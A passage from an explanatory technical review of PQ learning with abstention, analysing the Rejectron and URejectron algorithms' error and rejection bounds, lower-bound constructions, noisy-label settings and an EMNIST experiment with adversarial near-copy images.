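which limits both rates to this value. The square root arises because Rejectron uses many classifiers. An ordinary learner outputs one classifier, and its error rate when P = Q is roughly d/n, ignoring logarithms. Rejectron's accepted set depends on about 1/ε classifiers, so the limit on its rejection rate is roughly d/(εn). This equals ε when ε is about √(d/n).

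*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a newer PQ learner with a similar trade-off. The user chooses a permitted rejection rate η, and the upper bound on the error rate is proportional to 1/η.

### The guarantee for later inputs

The PQ theorem applies when the test inputs are independent draws from some distribution Q. For any P, Q, f in C, n and δ > 0, Rejectron run with ε = ε* satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

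err_Q ≤ 2ε* and rej_P ≤ ε*, where ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

These rates apply to the whole distributions, not just the batch. The proof for rejections again relies on counting rules, and shows that a rule that accepts all n training inputs is unlikely to reject much of P.

For errors, the proof has to extend the bound from the batch to Q. The set of inputs that Rejectron accepts and misclassifies depends on f, h and the disagreeing classifiers, so Sauer's lemma limits the number of such sets too. If one of these sets has probability above 2ε under Q, it is very unlikely that a fraction ε or less of a large sample from Q falls in it. The error rate on the batch is at most ε, so the error rate on Q is probably at most 2ε.

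This last step needs enough test inputs. Users can choose an ε larger than ε* to get fewer rejections and more errors, but the theorem does not cover an ε much smaller than ε*. In the transductive setting, any ε works because the error limit concerns only the batch.

The table gives the limits for d = 10 and δ = 0.05. The last column is for ordinary learning without abstention when P = Q. It uses the bound 2d log₂(3n)/n on the average error rate from *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD (out-of-distribution) test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021).

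| n | Transductive: limit on each rate | PQ: limit on rej_P (ε*) | PQ: limit on err_Q (2ε*) | Ordinary learning: limit on average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17% | 29% | 57% | 3.0% |
| 100,000 | 5.9% | 10% | 20% | 0.36% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0% | 3.4% | 6.8% | 0.043% |

With 10,000 examples, the PQ theorem's upper bound on errors is above 50%, the error rate of random guessing. The theorem guarantees that rej_P + err_Q is at most 5% only with about 4.6 million labelled examples and as many test inputs, whereas the ordinary bound reaches 5% with about 5,600 examples.

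Richer classes need even more examples. Linear classifiers for images of 28 by 28 pixels have d = 785, and even a million examples give an ε* of about 0.30. Rejectron may do much better than these worst-case limits on real data, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Why some classes need so many training examples

For some classes, no learner can beat a rate of order √(d/n). Goldwasser and colleagues prove this with a construction. For d = 2 and n = 100, P is uniform on the integers from 1 to 800, and Q is uniform on the first 40. The target f gives label 1 to two of those 40 integers, picked at random, and label 0 to everything else. The learner may know all of this except which two integers have label 1.

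A hundred training inputs reveal the labels of only about 12% of the integers. Around 35 of the first 40 remain unseen, and they almost certainly include at least one of the two with label 1. Nothing distinguishes one unseen integer from another, so the learner may as well treat them all alike. The proof assumes only that at least 20 of the 40 integers are unseen and that at least one of these has label 1, which happens at least half the time. The learner then has three choices:

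- If it rejects the unseen integers, it rejects at least 20/800 = 0.025 of P.
- If it predicts 0 on them, it makes errors on at least 1/40 = 0.025 of Q.
- If it predicts 1 on them, it makes errors on at least 18/40 = 0.45 of Q.

So rej_P + err_Q is at least 0.025 in at least half of cases. Its true average is about 0.044 for either of the first two choices.

The number 40 makes the first two choices equally bad. If Q covered only the first 10 integers, the learner could reject them all and lose only 10/800, or 1.25%, of P. If Q covered the first 200, the learner could predict 0 on all of them and be wrong on only 2/200, or 1%, of Q. With 40 integers, rejecting them all loses 5% of P, and predicting 0 on them all can be wrong on up to 5% of Q. In general, P covers 8n integers and Q covers √(8dn) of them. With four times as much training data, Q covers twice as many integers and both percentages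 halve, so they shrink in proportion to √(d/n).

If Q were the same as P, predicting 0 everywhere would have an error rate of at most 2/800, or 0.25%, which matches the ordinary d/n rate. The shifted Q makes the same two mistakes twenty times as frequent. Even unlimited unlabelled test inputs don't help here, because Q is already known.

This lower bound matches the PQ theorem's rate up to a logarithmic factor, but the numbers are far apart. For d = 10 and n = 100,000, the lower bound only rules out an average of rej_P + err_Q below about 0.09%, while the PQ theorem's bound is 30%. A better algorithm or a sharper proof might therefore guarantee 5% with far fewer than 4.6 million examples.

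The lower bound also does not apply to every class. It applies to intervals, since an interval can contain a single integer and the construction then works with d = 1. For thresholds, however, the unanimity rule makes no errors under any Q and rejects only the gap around the cutoff, which holds at most 2/(n + 1) of P on average. More generally, *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) shows that a learner that never errs can reject at most s/(n + 1) of P on average, where s is the star number. A learner can therefore do much better than √(d/n) on classes with a small star number.

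Jiang's results also show that abstention alone does not cause the slower rate. Suppose P = Q and the loss for an error is K times the loss for an abstention. For any fixed K and any fixed class of finite VC dimension, the lowest average loss a learner can guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

Restricting the adversary can also give a faster rate. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) allow only small changes to genuine test inputs and obtain a rate of d/n, up to logarithmic factors. They assume that some classifier in the class labels inputs correctly even after changes two-thirds as large as the adversary's. Their learner may still fail to find a classifier that meets its conditions, and then it has no guarantee.

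### Why the test batch must also be large

The construction with 800 integers shows that the number of training examples must be of order d/ε² to keep rej_P + err_Q below ε. In the transductive setting, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the number of test inputs, m, must also be of this order. Each genuine input is a large share of a small batch, so even a few needless rejections raise the rejection rate substantially.

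Let d = 2 and m = 100, with 100,000 training inputs. P is uniform on 800,000 integers, two of which have label 1. The adversary picks 14 integers with label 0 from the original batch and one integer with label 1, none of which appeared in training. It puts six copies of each into the altered batch and fills the last ten places with an input that the learner knows has label 0.

The learner can't tell which of the 15 integers has label 1. If it rejects all of them, it rejects at least 14% of the original batch. If it predicts 0 on all of them, it makes six errors, for an error rate of 6%, and if it predicts 1, the error rate is 84%. With a batch of 10,000, the adversary would use 141 integers with label 0 and 70 copies of each integer. Rejecting all the integers would then reject about 1.4% of the original batch, and predicting 0 would give an error rate of 0.7%. Making the batch a hundred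 times as large reduces both rates by a factor of about ten.

This argument doesn't apply to the PQ setting, where far fewer test inputs might be enough. Goldwasser and colleagues think a lower bound of order √(1/n) + 1/m can probably be proved there. Such a bound would require only about 1/ε test inputs.

### How many test inputs a PQ learner rejects

A user cares about rejections on Q, but the PQ theorem limits only rejections on P. Total variation distance connects the two. It is half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all inputs x, so it is 0 when P = Q and 1 when P and Q have no inputs in common. Goldwasser and colleagues show that

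rej_Q ≤ rej_P + (total variation distance between P and Q).

This holds because we can draw an input from Q by first drawing one from P and then changing it with a probability equal to the distance. The classifier rejects the result only if it would have rejected the original input or if the input changed.

The third NeurIPS referee worried that the classifier might reject much of Q, and asked whether this bound could be improved. The bound can be very loose. Suppose the training images show 100 species of mushroom equally often, and the test images show ten species equally often, nine of them familiar and one new. The new species contributes 0.1 to the distance. Each of the nine familiar species makes up 10% of Q but only 1% of P, so together they contribute 0.81, and the total distance is 0.91. If the classifier rejects nothing from P, the bound allows it to reject 91% of Q. But such a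 classifier must accept all nine familiar species, so it can reject only the new one, which is 10% of Q.

Total variation distance is so large here because the familiar species have become ten times as common, but this change alone need not cause any rejections. Goldwasser and colleagues give a second bound, which deals with such changes in frequency. Inputs that are at most k times as likely under Q as under P contribute at most k × rej_P to the rejections on Q. In the mushroom example with k = 10, this gives

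rej_Q ≤ 10 × rej_P + 0.1.

The factor of 10 matters if rej_P is not zero. If a classifier rejects one familiar species, rej_P is only 1%, but that species could make up 10% of Q, so rej_Q could reach 20%. For d = 10 and n = 100,000, the PQ theorem guarantees only that rej_P is at most 10%, so the bound on rej_Q exceeds 100%. A low rejection rate on P therefore does little to limit the rejection of inputs that are rare in training but common in use.

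Kalai and Kanade avoid this problem by counting rejections on Q directly. In their model each abstention on a test input costs a fixed amount α and each error costs 1. Their algorithm chooses its abstentions to minimise the worst total cost over all classifiers in the version space. Its average cost is at most

α × (total variation distance) + 2d log₂(3n)/n.

The second term is the ordinary d/n rate. This is consistent with the √(d/n) lower bound because Kalai and Kanade do not separately limit rejections on P. In the construction with 800 integers, the distance is 0.95, so their bound allows the learner to abstain on 95% of the test inputs. They also prove a version of the bound that handles changes in frequency, which lowers the limit on average cost from about 0.19 to 0.06 in the mushroom example with α = 0.2, d = 10 and n = 100,000.

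A PQ learner can keep the familiar mushrooms and reject only the new ones, while other learners must accept or reject the whole test set. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, define a learner of this second kind that doesn't have to accept unless P = Q, so it could reject the whole batch of mushrooms. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) observes that any PQ learner can be turned into a whole-set learner that also accepts when the total variation distance between P and Q is small.

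### Adversaries who choose inputs after seeing S

Whether the first NeurIPS referee's objection about an arms race succeeds depends on whether the learner computes a new S for the new inputs.

If it does, the adversary can't push the error rate on the batch above ε, however well it predicts S. In the interval example with ten test inputs and ε = 0.15, Rejectron accepted one test input at 5.5, where h might be wrong. An adversary who knows this might put a second copy of 5.5 in the batch. But an interval around 5.5 would then score 0.2, so Rejectron would reject both copies.

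The referee is right if the learner keeps using the old S. Once the adversary knows that S contains 5.5, it can send that number a thousand times, just as the spammer repeats an image. The classifier will answer 0 every time, which is wrong if the true interval contains 5.5.

The defence is to collect the new inputs into a batch and compute a new S, while h can stay the same. The interval around 5.5 then scores close to 1, and Rejectron rejects it. The adversary can't win by repeating the attack and studying each new S, because the limit on errors is certain for every batch, and the limit on rej_P holds for all possible batches at once with probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample. This defence requires waiting for each batch to fill and making up to 1/ε + 1 further ERM calls per batch.

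A fixed S is also safe if later inputs come from the same Q as the batch, which is the case the PQ theorem covers. Goldwasser and colleagues note that their proof can be extended to an adversary who chooses Q after seeing h. But if Q changes after the learner has computed S, for instance because a new disease appears, the theorem no longer limits the error rate. For each later input, Kalai and Kanade replace the first input in the test batch with the new one and rerun their algorithm. This extends their limit on average loss to new inputs from Q, but it requires a full run for each one.

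These arguments also depend on the theorem's other assumptions. In *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021) attacked a variant of Rejectron that used a deep neural network to classify traffic signs. Some nearly invisible changes to the images got past the rejection step and caused many errors. The variant also rejected every image in a test of harmless changes, such as slightly higher brightness. Both results are consistent with the theorem, because it requires an exact ERM and a class whose VC dimension is small compared with the number of examples, and its limit on false rejections covers only unaltered inputs.

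A learner cannot wait for a batch when it must answer each input before the next one arrives. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) studies such a setting, in which an adversary inserts inputs into a stream. Its guarantees cover every class of finite VC dimension if the adversary fixes its inputs in advance, but only a narrower family of classes if the adversary can react to the learner's answers.

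## Noisy labels and classes without a perfect classifier

Rejectron's limit on errors assumes that f agrees with h on every training input, so f incurs no penalty in the search for disagreeing classifiers. This can fail if some training labels are wrong, because h may learn the mistakes. It can also fail if no classifier in C is right about every input, because f is then only the most accurate one available. With the default weight Λ = n + 1, a single disagreement between f and h on the training data gives f a negative score. Rejectron then never chooses f and may stop while h is wrong on much of the test batch.

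Suppose again that the classifiers are intervals, and that the training inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 10. Let f be [3.8, 4.2], so that 4 should have label 1, but suppose its recorded label is 0. All ten training labels are then 0, and the ERM returns the empty interval as h. Five of the ten test inputs are at 4, and the others are at 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8. Since f disagrees with h on half the test inputs and one of the ten training inputs, it scores 0.5 − 11 × 0.1 = −0.6. No classifier scores above 0, so Rejectron accepts the whole batch, and h mislabels the five inputs at 4.

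With Λ = n + 1, Rejectron never rejects a training input. An adversary who knows of one wrong label that h reproduces can exploit this by filling the batch with copies of that input.

With Λ = 3, f scores 0.5 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.2. If ε = 0.15, Rejectron adds f or a similar interval to its list, rejects the five test inputs at 4 and makes no errors on the rest. But it also rejects one of the ten training inputs. If the recorded label was right, these rejections were needless.

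Goldwasser and colleagues analyse two remedies: cleaning the labels before running Rejectron, and lowering Λ.

### Cleaning the labels under Massart noise

In the Massart noise model, f is in C, but each training label is flipped with a probability η(x) that depends on the input x. An adversary may choose these probabilities, as long as none exceeds a limit η below 1/2. For example, readers might mislabel 2% of clear scans and 30% of faint ones. Every input's correct label is still more likely than the wrong one, so enough labelled data can reveal f.

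The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the ERM on N extra noisy examples from P to obtain a classifier ĥ.
2. Take n further inputs from P and replace their recorded labels with the labels that ĥ gives them.
3. Run Rejectron on these n examples and the test inputs, with Λ = n + 1 as usual.

If ĥ labels all n inputs correctly, Rejectron receives clean data, and the PQ theorem applies almost unchanged, with the term 8 ln(16/δ)/n in ε* becoming 8 ln(32/δ)/n. The error rate still counts disagreements with f, not with the noisy labels.

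ĥ can recover f because disagreeing with f increases the expected number of errors even on noisy labels. At x, a classifier contradicts the noisy label with probability η(x) if it agrees with f and 1 − η(x) if it disagrees. Each disagreement therefore adds at least 1 − 2η to the expected number of errors. With η = 0.1, a classifier that differs from f on 1% of P has an error rate on noisy labels at least 0.8 percentage points above f's. An ERM trained on enough noisy data has almost as low an error rate on noisy labels as f, so it must agree with f on almost all of P.

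But Rejectron with Λ = n + 1 needs all n labels to be correct, because one wrong label can mislead it. The proof therefore requires ĥ to differ from f on at most δ/(2n) of P, which is 2.5 inputs in a million for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. To achieve this, the number of extra examples N must be of order

dn² / (δ²(1 − 2η)²).

With d = 10, n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and η = 0.1, this is about 600 billion labelled examples, ignoring constant factors. With η = 0.4 it is 10 trillion. Either amount gives only the guarantee that 10,000 clean examples would give, which limits rejections to 29% and errors to 57%.

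The result shows that PQ learning remains possible under Massart noise with a polynomial number of examples, but that number is too large for practical use. The true requirement may be much smaller, because the proof relies on a general learning bound that holds for any kind of noise, in which N grows with the inverse square of the permitted excess error.

Stronger assumptions can make noise much less harmful. Heinzler adapts the unanimity rule for thresholds to a stream in which each label is flipped at random with the same probability η. The limits on errors and abstentions are not much worse than with clean labels, but the learner must know the distribution of the genuine inputs, and the algorithm's settings depend on η.

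A user also has to judge whether the noise fits the assumed noise model. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (2025) studies algorithms that check such assumptions against the data while learning. Its results for Massart noise concern linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, with Gaussian inputs.

### A classifier with small error on both distributions

Massart noise excludes systematic mistakes. If a clinic misreads every scan that shows a certain rare disease, more scans from the same clinic only repeat the mistake. Goldwasser and colleagues cover such cases with a semi-agnostic setting. They assume only that some f in C disagrees with the labels on at most a share η of each distribution, training and test, and that the learner knows η. The error rate now counts accepted test inputs on which h differs from the actual label.

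Some assumption like this is necessary, because otherwise every test label could be the opposite of what the training data suggest. The setting even allows an input's correct label to change between training and use, as long as few enough inputs are affected.

Here the learner runs Rejectron directly on the imperfect labels, but with a much smaller Λ. Each round of the search still needs only one ERM call, even if Λ is not a whole number. For Λ = 3.5, the artificial dataset can contain seven copies of each training input and two of each remaining test input. The algorithm still finds at most 1/ε disagreeing classifiers.

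Lowering Λ reduces errors. Suppose f is wrong on a share η of the training labels. The base classifier h has the fewest training errors of any classifier in C, so it is wrong on at most the same share, and f and h disagree on at most 2η of the training inputs. The penalty in f's score is therefore at most 2Λη. When Rejectron stops, f scores at most ε, so f and h disagree on accepted inputs that make up at most ε + 2Λη of the batch. Adding f's own mistakes on the test labels gives

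error rate on the batch ≤ ε + 2Λη + η,

if f is also wrong on a share η of the batch.

But lowering Λ also increases rejections. Since h always scores 0, the classifier chosen in each round never has a negative score. The share of test inputs it newly removes is therefore at least Λ times the share of training inputs on which it differs from h. The shares removed over all rounds add up to at most 100% of the test inputs, so Rejectron rejects at most 1/Λ of the training inputs.

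To balance the two effects, Goldwasser and colleagues set

Λ = 1/√(8η + ε*²), where ε* = 4√((d ln(2n) + ln(48/δ))/n).

They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

- error rate on the test distribution ≤ 2√(2η) + 2η + 4ε*,
- rejection rate on the training distribution ≤ 4√(2η) + 4ε*.

With enough data, ε* is close to zero and the limits depend only on η. The table gives these limits, along with a lower bound of √(η/8) on the sum of the two rates, which no learner can beat in general.

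| η | Λ | Limit on error rate | Limit on rejection rate | Lower bound on their sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 35 | 2.8% | 5.7% | 0.35% |
| 0.1% | 11 | 9.1% | 18% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 3.5 | 30% | 57% | 3.5% |
| 5% | 1.6 | 73% | none | 7.9% |

These guarantees are weak. If training and test data came from the same distribution, an ordinary ERM with ample data would have an error rate of about 1% at η = 1%, without abstaining. Above η of about 3%, the theorem no longer limits rejections, and limiting them to 5% requires an f that is wrong on fewer than one label in 12,800. The limits are looser for smaller samples. With η = 1%, d = 10, δ = 0.05 and a million examples, they are 50% for errors and 76% for rejections. With 10,000 examples, both exceed 100%.

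Some of the gap between these limits and the lower bound comes from the proof, which doubles several quantities to go from samples to whole distributions. With unlimited data, these factors of two can shrink towards one. For η = 1% and Λ = 7, the same two arguments then give limits of about 15% on the error rate and about 14% on the rejection rate. The square root remains even with better constants.

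### Why a one per cent labelling error costs so much

Goldwasser and colleagues prove the lower bound with a class of classifiers that each give label 1 to a single integer and label 0 to all others. For η = 1%, the construction works as follows:

- In the training distribution, each of the integers from 1 to 14 has a probability of 0.5%, and 15 has the remaining 93%. Every training label is 0.
- The classifier f gives label 1 to one of the first 14 integers, picked at random. It is therefore wrong on 0.5% of the training distribution, which is within the permitted 1%.
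- In the test distribution, the first 14 integers are equally likely, and f labels all of them correctly.

The training labels contain no information about which integer f picked, so the learner may as well treat all 14 alike. If it rejects them, it rejects 7% of the training distribution. If it predicts 0 on them, it is wrong on 1/14 of the test inputs, or about 7.1%. If it predicts 1, it is wrong on 13/14 of them. The sum of the two rates is therefore at least 7%. (The general formula gives only 3.5% because the proof rounds generously.)

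With k integers instead of 14, rejecting them all gives a loss of kη/2, and predicting 0 on them all gives a loss of 1/k. As in the lower bound for clean labels, the worst k for the learner is the one that makes these two losses equal. Their product is η/2 for every k, so they are equal when each is √(η/2), which is much larger than η when η is small.

A 1% error rate is harmless in ordinary learning because the mistakes stay at 1% of the inputs. When the test distribution shifts, inputs that were rare in training can make up the whole batch, so the classifier can be wrong on all of it. The learner could easily avoid this if it could identify which 1% of the training labels were unreliable. Since it can't, it must either reject every suspicious region or accept the errors in one of them.

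More data does not help here, because the integer specified by f has the wrong label every time it appears in training. Under Massart noise, most of its copies would have the correct label. The lower bound for clean labels, by contrast, shrinks as n grows, because a larger clean sample provides the labels of more integers.

The training data also look clean, since a classifier that picks some integer above 15 fits every label. A user therefore cannot find η by measuring the training error of the best classifier, because the relevant f must also do well on the test labels, which the learner never sees. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that PQ learning may be especially hard on tasks where machine learning cannot reach a low error rate.

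### Later bounds and the need to know η

The learner needs to know η only to balance the rejection and error rates. Ignoring sampling terms, Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem limits the rejection rate to 2/Λ and the error rate to 8Λη + 2η for any Λ. A user who doesn't know η can choose Λ = 20 and be confident of rejecting at most about 10% of the training distribution, but can't tell what limit the theorem puts on the error rate. That limit is about 16% if η is 0.1%, but if η is 1% it exceeds 100%, which makes it useless.

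Later papers have found the same trade-off. Klivans and colleagues let the user choose a rejection rate ρ and obtain an error rate of order λ/ρ, where λ is the smallest sum of training and test error that any classifier in C achieves. This extends their theorem for converting learners that accept or reject whole test sets into PQ learners. They add that, at a rejection rate of ρ, no PQ learner can guarantee an error rate of lower order than λ/ρ, even with unlimited data and computing time. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* reaches the same error rate for particular classes and training distributions. If λ is known, choosing ρ close to √λ makes the rejection and error rates both of order √λ.

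Later work has removed the need to know η when users fix the rejection rate in advance, as Rejectron's own theorem already did, but not when they want a numerical limit on errors. It has not improved the square root. Montasser restated the original result in 2023 with the same lower bound and the same known η. The newer bounds leave their constant factors unspecified, so they do not improve on figures such as 30% and 57%.

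Learners that accept or reject the whole test set can avoid the square root. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* gives such learners an error rate of order λ when they accept, plus a term for the amount of shift they tolerate. They are required to accept only when the total variation distance between the training and test inputs is small, in which case mistakes that are rare in training cannot dominate the test set. In the construction with 14 integers the distance is 0.93, so such a learner may reject the whole test set without violating its guarantee.

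## URejectron and the handwriting experiment

Rejectron compares every other classifier with h, so it needs the training labels. Goldwasser and colleagues give an unsupervised version, URejectron, which chooses the accepted set S from the training and test inputs alone. It looks for two classifiers in C that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs, and rejects every input where they disagree. The user trains h separately, before or after this search.

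### Searching for pairs of classifiers

In each round, URejectron finds the pair c, c′ in C with the highest score:

score(c, c′) = (share of test inputs that are in S and on which c and c′ differ) − Λ × (share of training inputs on which c and c′ differ).

Λ is again n + 1, so the two classifiers in the best pair agree on every training input. The rounds continue as in Rejectron until no pair scores above ε, and the algorithm selects at most 1/ε pairs.

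In the earlier interval example, the training inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, and the ten test inputs include five at 3.5, two at 7.5 and one at 5.5. The intervals [3.1, 3.9] and [7.1, 7.9] agree on all the training inputs, since neither contains one, but they differ on seven of the ten test inputs, so the pair scores 0.7. URejectron then rejects any input in either interval. In the next round no pair scores more than 0.1, which is below ε = 0.15, so URejectron stops. It has rejected the same seven test inputs as Rejectron.

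In the realizable setting, URejectron has the same transductive guarantee as Rejectron, which limits errors in the altered batch and rejections in the original one. The limit on errors holds because URejectron can't stop while any pair it considers has a score above ε. The pair h and f is one of these, since both belong to C and agree on every training input, and their score is the error rate on the batch.

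This argument works for every f in C at once, so the same S can be used for several tasks. A hospital could compute S for a collection of scans, then train one classifier for tumours and another for pneumonia. The limit on errors would apply to both classifiers, as long as both targets are in C.

The proof of the rejection limit counts rules, as before, but each round now adds two classifiers instead of one. For d = 10, n = 100,000 and ε = 0.0594, URejectron's rule depends on at most 32 classifiers and Rejectron's on at most 17. Counting the rules directly gives a limit of about 5.6% on rejections in the original batch, compared with 3% for Rejectron. The two theorems state the same limit only because the proof for Rejectron rounds its 17 classifiers up to 2/ε, or about 34.

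### What ignoring the labels gains and costs

URejectron suits problems with more than two classes because, unlike Rejectron, it has no labels to flip. Two classifiers either agree or differ on an input, however many classes there are. The user can pair S with any classifier trained separately. The error argument applies unchanged to more than two classes, but the theorem covers only two because its limit on rejections uses the VC dimension, which is defined for two labels.

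The search requires a stronger ERM. For each pair, let dis(x) be 1 where c and c′ differ and 0 where they agree. Goldwasser and colleagues call the class of all such functions DIS, and they assume an ERM for DIS instead of C. In each round, URejectron runs this ERM on an artificial dataset that contains Λ copies of each training input with label 0 and one copy of each test input still in S with label 1. The pair whose dis function makes the fewest errors on this dataset has the highest score.

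This amounts to training a classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs, except that the classifier must describe a disagreement between two members of C. This restriction makes the search harder. If C consists of straight lines in the plane, each function in DIS marks either the strip between two parallel lines or a pair of opposite wedges between two crossing lines. An ERM for single lines can't find the best strip or wedges, because the quality of one line depends on where the other is.

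URejectron's other drawback is unnecessary rejection. Suppose in the interval example the training inputs from 3 to 8 have label 1 and the rest have label 0. Every interval that fits these labels contains all the numbers from 3 to 8, so the test inputs at 3.5, 5.5 and 7.5 must have label 1. Rejectron finds no disagreeing classifier and correctly accepts the whole batch. URejectron ignores the labels, so it finds the same pair of intervals as before and rejects seven test inputs whose labels are certain.

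These extra rejections are consistent with the guarantee, which limits rejections only on the original batch. But they matter to a user whose test inputs are unevenly distributed yet easy to classify. With two classes and an ERM for C, Rejectron is the better choice.

### Rejecting inputs that are far likelier under Q

A simpler idea is to reject any input that is much more likely under Q than under P. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this would work if the learner knew both distributions. For a chosen ε, let the accepted set be

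S* = all x with Q(x) ≤ P(x)/ε.

With ε = 0.05, S* accepts an input if it is at most 20 times as likely under Q as under P.

Every rejected input has P(x) < εQ(x). Adding these inequalities over all rejected inputs shows that the rejection rate on P is at most ε, since the probabilities under Q add up to at most 1. Every accepted input has Q(x) ≤ P(x)/ε, so moving from P to Q can multiply the errors on accepted inputs by at most 1/ε. If h has an error rate of ε² on P, its error rate on Q is therefore at most ε, and

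rej_P + err_Q ≤ 2ε.

For ε = 0.05, h must be wrong on at most 0.25% of P, and the sum is at most 10%. An ordinary learner's error rate on P is roughly d/n, ignoring logarithms, so setting ε² equal to d/n makes ε about √(d/n). Even with full knowledge of P and Q, the rate is therefore the same as Rejectron's, as the lower bound requires.

S* also gives the tightest limit on rejections under Q. If a set rejects no more of P than S* does, it also rejects no more of Q than S* does. In the earlier example with 100 familiar mushroom species and one new one, ε = 0.1 gives an S* that rejects only the new species.

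A softer rule rejects fewer inputs with the same limit on errors. The classifier can accept an input x outside S* with probability P(x)/(εQ(x)) instead of always rejecting it. The chance that Q produces x and the classifier accepts it is still at most P(x)/ε. However, the classifier sometimes answers even on inputs that look very suspicious.

The difficulty is that a learner has only samples from P and Q. Goldwasser and colleagues use the birthday paradox to show that it can't learn S* in general. Consider two cases:

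- P and Q are both uniform over the same trillion inputs, so S* accepts everything.
- A random half of the trillion inputs belongs to P and the other half to Q, each distribution being uniform over its half. S* then rejects every input that Q can produce.

Suppose the learner draws 10,000 inputs from each distribution. In the first case, the chance that any input appears in both samples is only about one in 10,000. Repeats within a sample are just as rare in both cases. The learner therefore almost always sees 20,000 different inputs and can't tell from them which case it is in. It would need samples of around a million inputs, the square root of a trillion, for repeats to be common enough to tell the cases apart. For greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 levels of brightness, the number of possible inputs has almost 1,900 digits, so even its square root is far more samples than anyone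 could collect.

URejectron avoids this problem because it only needs to find regions where classifiers in C can disagree, not estimate P or Q. Suppose the trillion inputs are points on a line and C is the class of intervals. In the second case, the training and test inputs are thoroughly mixed, and the longest run of test inputs without a training input between them is typically about 13. A pair of intervals can cover two such runs, or roughly 0.3% of the test inputs. With ε = 0.01, URejectron accepts the whole batch, and h makes errors on at most 1% of it. S* would have rejected the whole batch because P and Q have no inputs in common, even though this doesn't matter to any interval.

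Time stamps cause a similar problem for the ratio rule. If every input carries its date, all the test inputs are later than all the training inputs, so S* rejects every test input. URejectron isn't affected if the classifiers in C ignore the date.

*Rejection via Learning Density Ratios* uses a ratio that compares the data distribution with an idealised distribution on which an already trained model would perform well, rather than comparing Q with P.

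### The experiment with handwritten letters

A user can approximate the ratio by training an ordinary classifier, called a distinguisher, to tell test inputs from training inputs. If the two samples are the same size and the distinguisher's probabilities are accurate, it gives x a probability Q(x)/(P(x) + Q(x)) of being a test input. Rejecting x when this probability exceeds 1/(1 + ε), which is about 95% for ε = 0.05, gives exactly S*.

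Goldwasser and colleagues tested this approach on EMNIST, a public collection of handwritten characters. They chose the lower-case letters a, d, e, h, l, n, r and t because each had more than 10,000 examples. They used 7,000 images of each letter, 56,000 in total, as the sample from P and set aside another 3,000 of each. They then built two test sets of 48,000 images each. Half of each set was the 24,000 lower-case images they had set aside.

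The other half of the adversarial set imitated a spammer who repeats one successful image. For each letter, the adversary ran h on the images set aside and took the first one that h misclassified. It then made 3,000 near-copies, each with the brightness of one pixel changed by at most 4 levels out of 256. The 24,000 adversarial images came from eight originals. The other half of the second, natural test set consisted of capital versions of the same eight letters. A capital A counted as the same class as a lower-case a, so h could still label it correctly.

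The researchers trained two kinds of model, a random forest (a vote among 100 decision trees) and a small neural network. On ordinary lower-case letters, the forest had an error rate of 3.6% and the network 1.3%. For each kind, one model classified the letters and another served as the distinguisher. The procedure ran for only one round and rejected images whose distinguisher score fell on the wrong side of a threshold, without searching for pairs of classifiers or using the weight Λ.

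Varying the threshold gives a curve of the rejection rate on P against the error rate on Q. A stricter threshold rejects more ordinary letters but reduces errors on the test set. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that a suitable threshold makes both rates low, and that the method rejects mostly adversarial images or capitals. The curves show errors as a fraction of accepted inputs only, so the error rates are higher than the definition of PQ learning would give.

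A user could not choose the threshold from such a curve, because computing its error rates requires the test labels. The user could use held-out training inputs to estimate how much of P each threshold rejects, but not how many errors remain on Q. The full URejectron uses ε to limit the error rate on the batch without any test labels.

For comparison, the researchers trained SelectiveNet, a neural network with a built-in option to reject, which Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv published in 2019. It learned from P alone, with a target acceptance rate of 70%.

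| Images | SelectiveNet's rejection rate | SelectiveNet's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lower-case letters (P) | 21.08% | 0.02% |
| Test set with capitals | 45.89% | 0.81% |
| Adversarial test set | 24.04% | 76.78% |

SelectiveNet did well on the set with capitals. Goldwasser and colleagues write that it rejected almost only capitals, but the table suggests that almost a quarter of its rejections on this set were lower-case letters, if it rejected the lower-case half at the same 21% rate as it did P.

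SelectiveNet failed on the adversarial set, as expected of a method that fixes S in advance. However, its reported error rate of 76.78% is puzzling. Half of the set consists of ordinary letters, which SelectiveNet almost always gets right. Even if it had accepted and misread all 24,000 near-copies, it would have misclassified only about 66% of the images it accepted. The researchers must have calculated the rate differently, perhaps on the near-copies alone.

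### What the referees made of it

The first NeurIPS referee of Goldwasser and colleagues' paper objected that the experiment had tested neither of the paper's algorithms. The referee regarded training a distinguisher as a baseline, because it is the obvious way to use a fixed set of unlabelled test inputs. A proper evaluation would have run URejectron for several rounds, with Λ, and shown whether it beat that baseline.

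This criticism is right. The experiment shows that unlabelled test inputs can expose an attack that defeats a rule fixed in advance, which supports the paper's general approach. It doesn't show that searching for disagreements adds anything to a distinguisher. The theory predicts a difference when no available distinguisher can isolate a suspicious cluster, as with straight lines, and when test inputs look new but their labels are certain. The experiment doesn't test the first case, because a random forest or neural network can pick out a small cluster of letters. It could have tested the second if Rejectron had been run for comparison, because a distinguisher tends to reject a capital whether or not h would have read it correctly.

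The referee also found the adversarial set too easy. Thousands of almost identical images stand out, and each of the eight originals accounts for 6.25% of the test set. The referee suggested blending pairs of misclassified images instead, which would give the adversary's half much more variety. The paper's introduction describes exactly this kind of repetitive attack, which supports the original design, but a spammer who knew about the defence would vary the images more.

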